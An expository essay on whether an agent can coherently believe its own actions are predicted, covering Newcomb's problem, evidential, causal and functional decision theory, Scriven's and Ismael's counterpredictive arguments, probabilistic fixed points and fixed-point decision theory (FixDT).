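# Can an agent believe that its own future actions are predicted?

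## What does it mean for an agent to predict itself, and to be predicted?

An agent predicts itself when it holds a belief about what it will do before it does it. Another party predicts the agent when it forecasts that action. Both are common. If a man orders coffee every morning, he expects to order it tomorrow, and the waiter expects him to. The combination becomes puzzling while the agent is still deciding, because it then treats several actions as open to it. If it also believes that someone has already forecast its action correctly, it seems to treat that action as settled, and it is not obvious that an agent can sensibly do both at once. This puzzle belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and aims, but it also raises a question from the philosophy of science about what it takes to test a belief.

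Here, an agent is a system that receives observations, computes, and takes actions. For example, an agent might observe each morning whether the sky is cloudy or sunny, then act by carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. If only today's sky matters, there are four such rules: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only under cloud, or carry it only under sun. A policy can also give probabilities ("under cloud, carry it nine times in ten") or depend on earlier observations ("carry it if there was cloud yesterday or today"). In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor distinguishes the policy from the program that implements it. Each program produces only one policy, but several programs can produce the same one.

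The agent's world model is its set of beliefs about what it will observe, including how its observations depend on its actions. Here it might contain "if I leave the umbrella behind when it is cloudy, I will probably get wet" and "if I carry it, I will stay dry". Each is an action-consequence belief, which has the form "if I take action A, I will observe O". The model has to cover actions that the agent will never take, because the agent needs alternatives to compare.

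A neighbour who has watched the agent for years writes "umbrella" or "no umbrella" on a slip of paper every night. The neighbour is a predictor, a third party that forecasts the agent's action before the agent acts. The prediction is disclosed if the neighbour hands over the slip at breakfast, and hidden if the slip stays in a sealed envelope until evening.

### Newcomb's problem

The neighbour's slip has no consequences, but in Newcomb's problem a million dollars depends on the prediction. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the puzzle, the chooser has every reason to trust the predictor's powers.

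A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can now change the contents. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

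| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to ask how much money each action would lead the agent to expect, given that it takes that action. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, and assume that R is the same for agents who take one box and agents who take two. A one-boxer gets the million whenever the predictor was right, and a two-boxer gets it whenever the predictor was wrong:

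- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the same threshold. The predictor therefore need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At 0.99, the figure used in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. For a prize M in the opaque box and a sure sum K in the clear one, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M), so it is only 0.55 even when the prize is just ten times the sure sum. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do, and many later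 writers have worked with predictors well short of perfect.

The calculation depends on what R measures. Suppose 99 of every 100 visitors take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. It is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box. A high overall success rate is therefore not enough, because the predictor must be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

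Neal adds the condition that nothing the agent privately knows about itself should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the action it takes. He illustrates how this can fail with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. The contestant is a philosophy graduate student who knows that almost all philosophy graduate students take both boxes. The only question the oracle asked her was whether she was one. Although nobody told her the prediction, she can work out before choosing that the oracle expects her to take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

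The case for two-boxing doesn't depend on probabilities. In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If the million is there, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is not, $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal to take both boxes whatever is inside, so the agent may as well do so without waiting for the signal.

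However, dominance reasoning works only when the possible states of the world are independent of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry opens with a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice, because the predictor decided beforehand whether to fill it. But they are not probabilistically independent of the choice, because learning that the agent one-boxed is strong evidence that the box was full. The dispute over the problem is about which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires.

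One-boxers argue that most people who took one box left rich. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by booking a better seat. Some philosophers think one-boxing is right if the predictor is perfectly reliable. The encyclopedia entry follows Howard Sobel in rejecting this, because the agent who takes a million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Two-boxers also disagree about why two-boxing is right. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, defends two-boxing but argues that the dominance principle behind the usual argument is false. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

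Three theories of choice address the problem. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory, it should take the action whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. Under functional decision theory, as described in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), it should consider which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome.

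An evidential agent one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes. A functional agent also one-boxes, because it regards itself and the predictor's model of it as being like two calculators doing the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but their answers will agree if both work properly. Functional decision theory is the newest of the three theories and has the least support among specialists. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the online "rationality community" take it very seriously, but that academic decision theorists do not.

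### Finding out that a belief is false

Both sides in that dispute assume that the agent believes the predictor is accurate. Whether an agent is entitled to that belief depends partly on whether it could ever discover that the belief was wrong. Here Taylor borrows from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would be incompatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry uses the conservation of energy as an example. A single working perpetual motion machine would refute the law, but no number of favourable cases could prove it. Popper also required that other people be able to test any report used to refute a theory.

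Taylor makes falsifiability relative to an agent, so it depends on what the agent can do. A statement is falsifiable for an agent when, if the statement is false, the agent could adopt some policy that would show it to be false. "If someone strikes this match, it will light" is falsifiable for a person who can strike the match and see what happens, but not for a person locked out of the room. Taylor also thinks the agent can do without the other people in Popper's account, since Robinson Crusoe could do science alone on his island.

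The definition requires that an exposing policy exist, but the agent need not know which policy it is. Suppose a terminal takes a number and prints "yes" or "no", and the agent believes it prints "yes" for every number. If it actually prints "no" for 7,341, then the policy of typing 7,341 would expose the belief as false, even though the agent has no reason to try that number before any other. A true statement can also be falsifiable, because falsifiability depends only on what the agent could have found out if the statement had been false.

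Beliefs about mutually exclusive actions also pass the test, which matters for any choice an agent makes only once. Consider the belief "if I carry the umbrella I will stay dry, and if I leave it I will get wet". On a given morning the agent can do only one of these things, so no policy tests both halves. But if the whole belief is false, at least one half is false, and a policy of taking the action described in that half would show that it is false. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes can therefore hold falsifiable beliefs about both of its options, although it will see how only one of them turns out.

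### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

With that definition, we can distinguish several beliefs that people tend to conflate when they talk about "knowing what I will do".

| Belief | What it is about | How the agent could find it false |
|---|---|---|
| "I will take A" | the agent alone | by taking any other action |
| "I will take whatever the known function f returns" | the agent alone | by computing f and acting differently |
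| "The hidden prediction equals my action" | the agent and a predictor | by acting, then reading the prediction and finding a mismatch |
| "If I take only the opaque box, it is full" | the agent's action and the box | by taking only that box and finding it empty |

If an agent believes that the function f predicts its actions, and it can compute f, then it can work out what it will do regardless of who wrote f. Suppose a neighbour wrote f after years of watching the agent, and the rule is "umbrella under cloud, otherwise none". The agent looks up, sees cloud, works out that f returns "umbrella", and concludes "I will take the umbrella". Taylor argues that an agent can falsify beliefs of this sort at will by doing something else.

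The belief that the hidden prediction is right is true if the agent takes the umbrella and the slip reads "umbrella", and also true if the agent leaves the umbrella and the slip reads "no umbrella". It rules out some combinations of slip and action, but it doesn't rule out either action. If we add the premise that the slip reads "umbrella", it follows that the agent will take the umbrella. The neighbour has that premise and the agent does not, so both can believe that the slip is right, but only the neighbour can infer from this what the agent will do.

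The belief "if I take only the opaque box, it is full" doesn't mention a predictor, but in Newcomb's problem it depends on one. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box. If the hidden prediction matches this action, the predictor forecast one-boxing and therefore filled the box. By the same reasoning, if the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty. This reasoning requires both the match between prediction and action and the rule for filling the box. If a neighbour predicts the agent's action accurately but never touches the boxes, the prediction matches the action but doesn't affect whether the box is full. If a sponsor fills the opaque box for every visitor, the belief is true without any prediction, but the box is also full when the agent takes both, so there is no longer a puzzle.

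"If I take only the opaque box, it is full" also has two readings. Evidential and causal theorists both accept it as a report of evidence, because learning that the agent had one-boxed would be a good reason to expect a million in the box. But causal theorists reject it as a claim about what the choice would bring about. On the approach that Robert Stalnaker proposed to David Lewis in 1972, the probability that one-boxing would have been predicted if the agent were to take one box equals the probability that one-boxing was predicted, whatever the agent does.

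If the predictor is imperfect, the agent's beliefs about the slip and the box are only probabilistic. The agent might believe that the prediction has a 99% chance of matching its action, and that the box is 99% likely to be full if it takes only that box. A single mismatch no longer refutes these beliefs, because a predictor with that accuracy will sometimes be wrong.

When an agent believes that someone has predicted its actions, we can ask whether the belief is consistent, whether the agent could test it, and whether it can guide a choice. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a neighbour writes on a slip of paper whether the agent will carry its umbrella. The belief "I will leave the umbrella at home, and the slip, which reads 'umbrella', is correct" is easy to test but contradicts itself. If the neighbour burns every slip unread, the belief that the slips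 always matched is consistent, but no policy the agent could follow would expose it if it were false. If the neighbour keeps the slips in a drawer, the agent can check them any evening, but the belief still gives it no reason to carry the umbrella or to leave it. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential and a causal decision theorist can agree that the agent's belief is consistent, on how to test it, and even on the value of R, and still disagree about which boxes to take.

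## Can an agent rely on a prediction of its action that it already knows?

If the neighbour hands over the slip at breakfast and it says "umbrella", the agent knows what the neighbour expects but can still leave the umbrella at home. It is therefore unclear how far the agent can rely on the slip. Taylor's argument starts from a simpler case, where the agent has only its own belief about what it will do.

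### Why "I will take A" is not a law

The agent believes "I will take action A". Taylor's argument against treating this belief as a law has five steps:

1. The agent can take at least one other action, B.
2. Believing "I will take A" does not stop it from taking B.
3. If it takes B, the belief is false.
4. A law must hold whatever policy the agent adopts.
5. Therefore "I will take A" is not a law.

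The same steps apply to "I will take whatever f returns", as long as the agent can finish computing f before it acts and can make its action depend on the result. It can then adopt the policy "compute f, then do something else". For example, if f is a rule that the neighbour wrote, the agent can check each morning which action the rule returns and take a different one.

Two examples help explain step 4. If the statement "if someone strikes this match, it will light" is true, it stays true whether or not the agent strikes the match. "I will carry the umbrella" may also be true today, but the agent had a policy available that would have made it false. Both statements are falsifiable in Taylor's sense, but the agent can falsify the umbrella statement at will, meaning that it could make the statement false even if it is in fact true.

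A statement can be true without being a law. A man who orders coffee every morning is probably right to expect that he will order it tomorrow, and a function that always returns "coffee" may have predicted him correctly for ten years. Taylor's argument shows that the man should not use these predictions as limits on what he can do, not that they are mistaken. If he ruled out tea because the function returns "coffee", he would be mistaking a fact about his habits for a fact about what the café serves.

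One reader objected that determinism does not require anyone to know the function. The universe might be the only machine that can compute it, and might do so no faster than events unfold. Taylor first wrote that her argument contradicts naive determinism. She now claims only that it contradicts a strong form of determinism, in which a known, computable function necessarily determines the agent's action.

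Her account of an agent that simulates itself depends on the same limit. Suppose the agent runs on a computer C and knows C's program. To learn what C will do at step t, it simulates C for t steps. But C has to run the simulation, so by the time it finishes, step t has passed and the agent can no longer act differently at that step.

A commenter in *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, a discussion thread on Taylor's argument, raised a different problem, which is that an agent's ability to take B is no evidence against "I will take A". Suppose we believe that a box holds a pear, and a trustworthy oracle tells us that we would see an apple if we looked. We can give up the belief without looking, because looking doesn't change what is in the box. But an agent that learns "if I took B, I would see myself taking B" has learned nothing about what happens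 if it takes A.

This is correct, but Taylor doesn't need to show that "I will take A" is false. To show that it is not a law, she only needs the policy of taking B to be available. A determinist can deny that this policy was available, and Taylor doesn't prove that it was. She assumes that agents can make choices, because otherwise a theory of decision would have no obvious purpose. The commenter would rather use purely hypothetical claims, such as "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". A determinist can accept such claims even about experiments that nobody could have run. Taylor replied that the two ways of speaking seem pretty much equivalent.

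The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a way to test whether people have the ability that Taylor assumes. A predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. The predictor can guess at random. If each round had one word that Scriven could not defy, as a sceptic might say, an all-knowing predictor would announce it, but a random guess would also have an even chance of being that word. The chance of missing it in all ten of ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024. Scriven defies all ten guesses, which is good evidence that people can act against an announced prediction when they want to. It doesn't show that someone who went along with a prediction could have defied it on that occasion, and a strict determinist would deny that they could.

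### A box that does the opposite of what it is told

It takes very little to build something that acts against every prediction it receives. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will show, and it shows the other one. She calls this a counterpredictive device, and a few lines of code would be enough to make one. A box with two inputs and two lights can respond in only four ways:

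| Type of box | Light if told "red" | Light if told "green" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Always green | green | green | "green" |
| Obliging | red | green | both |
| Contrary | green | red | neither |

A bystander who sees the word "red" go into the contrary box knows that the green light will come on. A predictor has trouble when its own forecast goes into the box, because to work out which light will come on, it needs to know a forecast it has not yet made. If it expects to say "red", it should expect the green light, so it should say "green" instead. But then it should expect the red light.

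The agent at breakfast can judge the slip in the same way. It can be sure that the slip is wrong if it always acts against the slip, however good the neighbour's record is, and sure that the slip is right if it always obeys. If it carries an umbrella every day regardless, the slip is right whenever it reads "umbrella". The agent therefore needs to know how it responds to slips. The neighbour's record helps only if the agent read the slips before acting, because an agent may behave differently when it has not seen the prediction.

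### Working out a prediction that nobody announced

Someone has to give Ismael's box the prediction. Scriven's main argument introduced this kind of behaviour as a limit on prediction. In that argument, the predictor does not reveal its forecast, but the chooser works out what it is.

Scriven calls a chooser "contrapredictive" if it cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. Suppose its best option is worth 10, its worst is worth 4, and surprising the predictor adds 7. If the predictor expects it to choose the best option, that option is still worth 10, but the worst is now worth 11. For a chooser to be contrapredictive, the value of surprise must exceed the gap between its best and worst options.

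The chooser also has all the information the predictor reasons from, and enough time to draw every relevant conclusion from it before choosing. Suppose this information implied that the chooser would take A. Even if the prediction were sealed in an envelope, the chooser would draw the same conclusion, realise that the predictor expects A, and take something else. The information would then have implied something false. So either the information contains a mistake, or it implies nothing about which option the chooser will take.

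The predictor can't succeed by working out its forecast and then reversing it, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. However many times the predictor reverses its forecast, it must settle on a final one, and the chooser acts against that. A third party who knows the final forecast can predict that the chooser will do something else, but with a hundred options this rules out only one. Scriven also notes that a chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors at once, since n predictors could cover every option between them.

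Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true and we could later explain exactly why the person acted as they did. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that his proof depends on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough, and the chooser can be sure of defeating it only if the chooser did too. But how much each one needs depends on how much the other has, because each has to model everything the other computes.

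Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need to perform more steps than the other. Then at most one of them can finish. If the predictor finishes first, the chooser never learns the forecast and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Scriven assumed that there are amounts of computing power that would let both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They think it is easy to accept by accident because two similar claims are true. For any chooser, some predictor has enough computing power to predict it, and for any predictor, some chooser has enough to escape it. It doesn't follow that any one predictor and chooser can both finish their calculations about each other.

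Scriven might instead imagine a chooser that can calculate for as long as it needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be equally unlimited. If either one finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle. They treat the whole argument as a proof that the premise is false. Their reply works against a chooser that has to calculate the forecast, but it doesn't help a predictor who has to announce it. As Ismael points out, the contrary box needs almost no computing power, and extra speed and memory don't help a predictor whose forecast goes into the box before the light comes on.

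### The paradox of predictability

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, the intelligence could calculate everything that will happen. The paradox of predictability arises if this intelligence is part of the universe and has to tell the contrary box which light the box will show. The box's design seems to guarantee that the forecast is wrong, even though determinism seems to guarantee that it is right.

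An intelligence outside the universe would not have this problem. It could predict both that the intelligence inside will say "red" and that the box will then show green, because the box never receives the outsider's prediction. The problem therefore does not refute determinism, but it remains to be explained why nothing inside a deterministic universe could perfectly predict a working contrary box that receives its predictions.

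Ismael's explanation is that an intelligence inside the universe can never have all the information it needs. Under Newton's laws, an object it has not found might exert a force on the box. To rule this out, the intelligence would have to know that its list of objects is complete, and no number of individual observations implies that. Under special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect the box only if light from it could reach the box in time. If the intelligence announces its forecast at noon and the box lights up one second later, influences from up to 300,000 kilometres further away can reach the box in that second, but they could not have reached the intelligence by noon.

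Ismael explains why the intelligence can't know that its information is complete. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that this doesn't solve the problem, because the paradox requires only that the information be correct. Suppose the intelligence gets tired of searching, guesses that its list is complete, and happens to be right. Its description of the world and the laws it has are then both correct, and together they imply which light will come on. But when it announces the answer, the box shows the other light.

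Dorst also doubts that every possible universe hides the information. He imagines one that works like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules determine each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. If the grid had clearly labelled edges, he sees no reason why a creature inside could not explore all of it and work out its complete state at some past moment.

Other explanations fail for similar reasons. Measurement errors are unavoidable and grow over time, but small ones wouldn't matter if we built a box whose green light comes on whenever a lever is anywhere within a wide range, and asked for a prediction only a moment beforehand. The laws might be impossible to compute, but many possible universes have laws that can be computed.

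Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. It relies on Humeanism about laws, the view that a law of nature is a pattern in everything that ever happens and doesn't make anything happen. On this view, the box's light is one of the events that the true laws have to fit. If the intelligence correctly applies some rules to correct data and predicts the wrong light, those rules were never the laws. Dorst sees no comparable explanation of why the intelligence must be wrong about the laws if they govern events and already exist at the time of the forecast.

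His solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future when the intelligence speaks, so it is incompatible with the common view that past, present and future events are equally real. Other philosophers, including Garrett and Joaquin, think no explanation is needed, because a correct forecast to a contrary box is simply a logical impossibility. Dorst agrees that we can't demand an explanation but would still like one, much as mathematicians look for a proof that shows why a theorem is true even after they have proved that it is.

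The agent should interpret the slip the same way whichever explanation is right. An announced prediction can be correct about an agent that ignores it or goes along with it, but not about one that reliably does the opposite.

### A faster copy of the agent

Taylor considers a way to give an agent an exact prediction of its action before it acts. The agent runs on computer C, and a much faster machine outside C runs a copy of C. The faster machine records what the copy does at step t and shows this to the original before the original reaches step t. The agent then seems to see its own action before taking it, and could do something else.

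The agent's action may depend on what the machine shows it, so the copy is a reliable guide only if it sees exactly what the original will see. The machine must therefore select what to show before it has the copy's response. Taylor concludes that the attempted paradox fails unless someone can explain how the machine makes this selection.

One way to find a correct prediction is trial and error. The machine first shows the copy the word "umbrella". If the copy takes the umbrella, the machine can show the original the same word and be right. If the copy leaves it behind, the machine starts again with "no umbrella". Either prediction works for an obliging agent, but both fail for a contrary one, however fast the machine is.

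The machine could also show the copy a blank screen, but this only shows what the agent does when it hasn't seen a prediction. A contrary agent might take its umbrella after seeing a blank screen and leave it at home after seeing "umbrella". The result can still be a good prediction as long as the machine hides it from the agent.

The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that we feel free because we generally can't find out what we will decide any faster than by going through the decision, or something at least as complex. Ismael thinks the real obstacle to predicting our own decisions is that a person who had a quicker method could look at its result and then do the opposite.

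### Announcing a probability

So far every prediction has been "you will do A", with no probability attached. A forecaster that can announce probabilities has more predictions to choose from. Let g(q) be the probability that the agent does A after hearing "you will do A with probability q". The announcement is accurate if g(q) = q, and such a value of q is called a fixed point of g.

If g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the agent's response jump, there is at least one fixed point. The difference g(q) − q is zero or positive at q = 0, because g(0) can't be below 0, and zero or negative at q = 1, because g(1) can't be above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must be zero at some q from 0 to 1 inclusive, and there g(q) = q.

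| How the agent responds to q | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|
| Ignores it: g(q) = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leans against it: g(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q | 0.5625 |
| Mirrors it: g(q) = 1 − q | 0.5 |
| Sharp contrarian: does A if q is below 0.5, otherwise not | none |
| Sharp conformist: does A if q is above 0.75, otherwise not | 0 and 1 |
| Matches it: g(q) = q | every value |

The second agent dislikes being predictable, but the forecaster can still predict it correctly. If the forecaster announces 0.5625, the agent does A with probability 0.9 − 0.3375, which is 0.5625. The sharp contrarian makes every announcement wrong, because it certainly does A if told a number below 0.5 and certainly doesn't if told 0.5 or higher. This is the same problem as the contrary box, with a range of numbers in place of two words.

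Scriven claimed that his contrapredictive chooser could defeat probabilities as easily as definite predictions. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from some group of options r% of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But a chooser who does this is the mirroring agent in the table, and makes an announcement of 50% come true. To defeat every announcement, the chooser's response must change discontinuously at some announced probability.

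A contrarian whose response is continuous but very steep can be predicted in theory, though hardly in practice. Suppose the probability that it does A falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Announcing exactly 0.5 is accurate. Announcing 0.495 instead makes the actual probability 0.75, so a change of half a percentage point makes the announcement wrong by more than 25 points.

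Continuity is also a strong assumption about a single agent. If the agent never randomises, each announcement leads it either to do A or not to, so g is always 0 or 1. Then g can be continuous only if the agent ignores announcements. Continuity is more plausible for a large group whose members change their minds at different points. Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast even though the forecast affects the vote. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument that year about public predictions of social events.

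Scriven accepted Simon's result but thought people had overstated it, because voters' response to a forecast may well jump at 50%. Suppose 54% of voters favour a candidate, but 6% of all voters will desert her if the forecast has her winning. If the pollster forecasts a win, she gets 48% and loses. If the pollster forecasts a loss, she gets 54% and wins, so no published figure is accurate. If only 3% would desert her, the pollster could publish "51%" and be right. An accurate forecast of victory is therefore possible only if the share of voters who would desert her is smaller than her margin above 50%.

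Simon's pollster also knows how the voters would have voted without a forecast and how forecasts change their votes, while the voters know neither. Scriven points out that a single voter who wanted to prove the forecast wrong, and was rich enough to repeat the poll, could learn both and make an exact forecast fail.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

When an agent's response has several fixed points, accuracy alone doesn't determine which prediction to announce. Ismael imagines asking an oracle, "What is the answer you are about to display?" Whatever it displays is correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. She thinks a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind. An agent that asks itself what it will decide can't get the answer wrong, because giving the answer is deciding. But it may still fail to do what it decided, as when someone decides to get up early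 and then stays in bed.

A forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, applies the same idea to self-confidence. People who think they can improve tend to work at it and become competent, while people who think they can't tend to give up. Either belief can turn out to be true of the person who holds it, and the post recommends choosing the more productive one. A commenter objected that a person is more like two agents, one that writes blog posts and another that likes lying in bed. The first may predict perfectly that the second will keep the person in bed. In that case, believing "I will get up" would not make it true, so the person doesn't have two self-fulfilling beliefs to choose between.

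FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, turns this idea into a formal proposal. Scott Garrabrant gave it the name, and he and several other researchers contributed to it. Most decision theories start with an agent that assigns probabilities to everything that might happen. FixDT starts with a function b, which takes any such assignment p and returns another. The agent uses b(p) to represent what would happen if it believed p. It then follows two rules:

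- It may adopt p only if b(p) = p, so that holding the belief doesn't make it inaccurate.
- Among the beliefs that pass this test, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

If the agent's beliefs have no influence on the world, b returns the same probabilities for every input, so it has one fixed point and the agent has no choice about what to believe. But suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run whenever the robot's probability that the motor will run is above 0.75. This is the sharp conformist in the table, with fixed points at 0 and 1. If the robot prefers the motor to run, it adopts the belief that the motor will certainly run, and the motor runs. The robot's actions are the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs, so it doesn't need a separate list of them.

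The robot's belief is consistent with Taylor's argument. "The motor will run" is true, and the robot is certain of it, but the statement is not a law. The robot could have adopted the opposite belief, which would then have been true instead.

Sometimes every level of confidence is a fixed point. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%, and if he is certain, he will make it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how confident he should be. Under the second rule of FixDT, he should be certain, assuming he wants to make it across.

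In practice the agent has to learn b from experience, and some fixed points are much easier to learn than others. Suppose the motor runs with probability 3q² − 2q³ when the robot believes it will run with probability q. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.6, the true probability is 0.648. If it keeps correcting its belief to match, the true probability rises to 0.716, then 0.803, and approaches 1. These corrections move beliefs away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. With different wiring, the robot could instead learn to leave the motor to chance and never learn to switch it fully on or off.

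An agent may never reach a fixed point, even one that attracts nearby beliefs. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true hypothesis about its motor and to a false one, on which the chance that the motor runs is always half of what the robot believes. At a belief of 1, the true hypothesis gives 1 and the false one gives 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the first rule forbids the robot to be certain that the motor will run. The only fixed point of the combined hypotheses is 0, so the robot believes that the motor won't run, and the motor doesn't run. Both hypotheses imply this outcome, so the robot never gets any evidence against the false one. It could test the false hypothesis by adopting a belief of 1, but that would break the first rule.

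People who publish forecasts can face the same difficulty. Imagine a news network whose reports of coming bank runs can cause or prevent those runs. It publishes only forecasts that it expects to come true, and if several would, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. Its honest reporters keep raising the next forecast to match, and the runs keep increasing. The executives could tell them to cut every forecast by 10% to bring the number of runs back down, but viewers who noticed would add the 10% back.

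## Can an agent believe that a hidden prediction of its action is correct?

If the neighbour's slip stays in its envelope until evening, the agent has nothing to obey or defy, but it can still believe that the slip is correct. We need to check whether this belief is consistent with the agent's belief that it could either carry the umbrella or leave it at home. Taylor's argument that the two are consistent starts with a computer that the agent may be running on, and we can extend it to a predictor.

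### "I effectively run on computer C"

Suppose a robot finds a computer, C, inside its own body. A camera supplies C's input, and C's output drives the motors. C also keeps a log of all its inputs, internal states and outputs, which the robot can read afterwards. The robot forms the hypothesis that it runs on C. Taylor names two ways in which this could be false:

- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that under that policy the agent would observe O at time t but C would observe something else.
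- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time t, such that under that policy the agent would take action A at time t but C would take a different action.

The robot can look for a mismatch by adopting a policy until time t and then comparing the log with what it saw and did. If it raised its left arm at noon and the log shows C raising the right arm, the hypothesis is false. Taylor calls the hypothesis "I effectively run on C" because she doesn't claim that running on a computer consists only of the absence of such mismatches.

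The conditions cover every policy the agent could adopt, so a machine that matches the agent only by chance does not meet them. A machine that plays back a fixed list of movements might match the robot all day, but the list would have stayed the same if the robot had moved differently. A second computer that always receives the same inputs as C and gives the same outputs meets the conditions. Taylor accepts that an agent may effectively run on several computers at once, since the conditions for one computer do not conflict with the conditions for another.

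The agent may also believe that C follows a particular program. It can test this by checking that each state in the log led to the next as the program specifies, but it can't test what C would do from states that C never reaches.

These beliefs seem to bring back an earlier problem. If the agent runs on C and knows C's program, the program looks like another known function f that returns the agent's action, and an agent can falsify "I will take whatever f returns" at will. Taylor replies that the timing limit from the case where the agent simulated itself applies here too. To falsify "I effectively run on C" on purpose, the agent must know C's output at some step t before it acts, but its simulation of C can't reach step t until t has passed. The agent could defy f more easily because it could finish computing f and then act, whereas C may run forever.

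An agent can sometimes find out what a program will do without simulating it. If C's program contains the instruction "at step t, output 'umbrella' whatever has happened so far", the agent can just read it. The agent then knows its action in advance, and the timing argument no longer explains how it could do otherwise. But no shortcut lets an agent contradict C. Suppose the agent's program makes it do the opposite of whatever it concludes C will output at step t. If it concluded that C will output "umbrella", it would leave the umbrella behind. Since the agent runs on C, C would then have output "no umbrella", and the conclusion would have been wrong. Such an agent never reaches a correct conclusion in time, whatever method it uses.

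The agent might also tamper with C by attaching a circuit, at an earlier time u, that forces C's output at time t to be "umbrella". The agent's decision at t then has no effect on C's output, so the agent does not effectively run on C at t. Taylor counts this as an exception to the hypothesis and sees no contradiction in it. She raises the case because the agent's action and C's output both seem to cause the umbrella to move, when one cause should be enough. She answers that the agent controls C's output at t either by attaching the circuit at u or, if it didn't attach one, by deciding at t.

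### A predictor with a copy of C

Suppose a predictor has a second computer, C′, with the same program and starting state as C. The predictor gives C′ the inputs that C will receive, runs it ahead of time, writes its output on a slip and seals this in an envelope. If the agent effectively runs on C, and C′ gives the same outputs as C, then the slip matches the agent's action. The predictor could also predict the output by analysing the program without running it.

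A faster copy caused trouble earlier because someone had to decide what prediction to show it. Here the copy and the original both see a sealed envelope, so that problem doesn't arise. But the predictor has to model more than C. If the agent might attach a circuit to C, a predictor who studied only C's program would get the action wrong.

A small model shows why sealing the envelope matters. The agent can take the umbrella or leave it, and there are two possible slips. A policy must specify what the agent does if it can read the slip and what it does if it can't.

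| Policy | Slips that match if the envelope is sealed | Slips that match if the agent reads the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | "umbrella" | "umbrella" |
| Always leave it | "no umbrella" | "no umbrella" |
| Obey the slip; if it is sealed, leave the umbrella | "no umbrella" | both |
| Defy the slip; if it is sealed, take the umbrella | "umbrella" | none |

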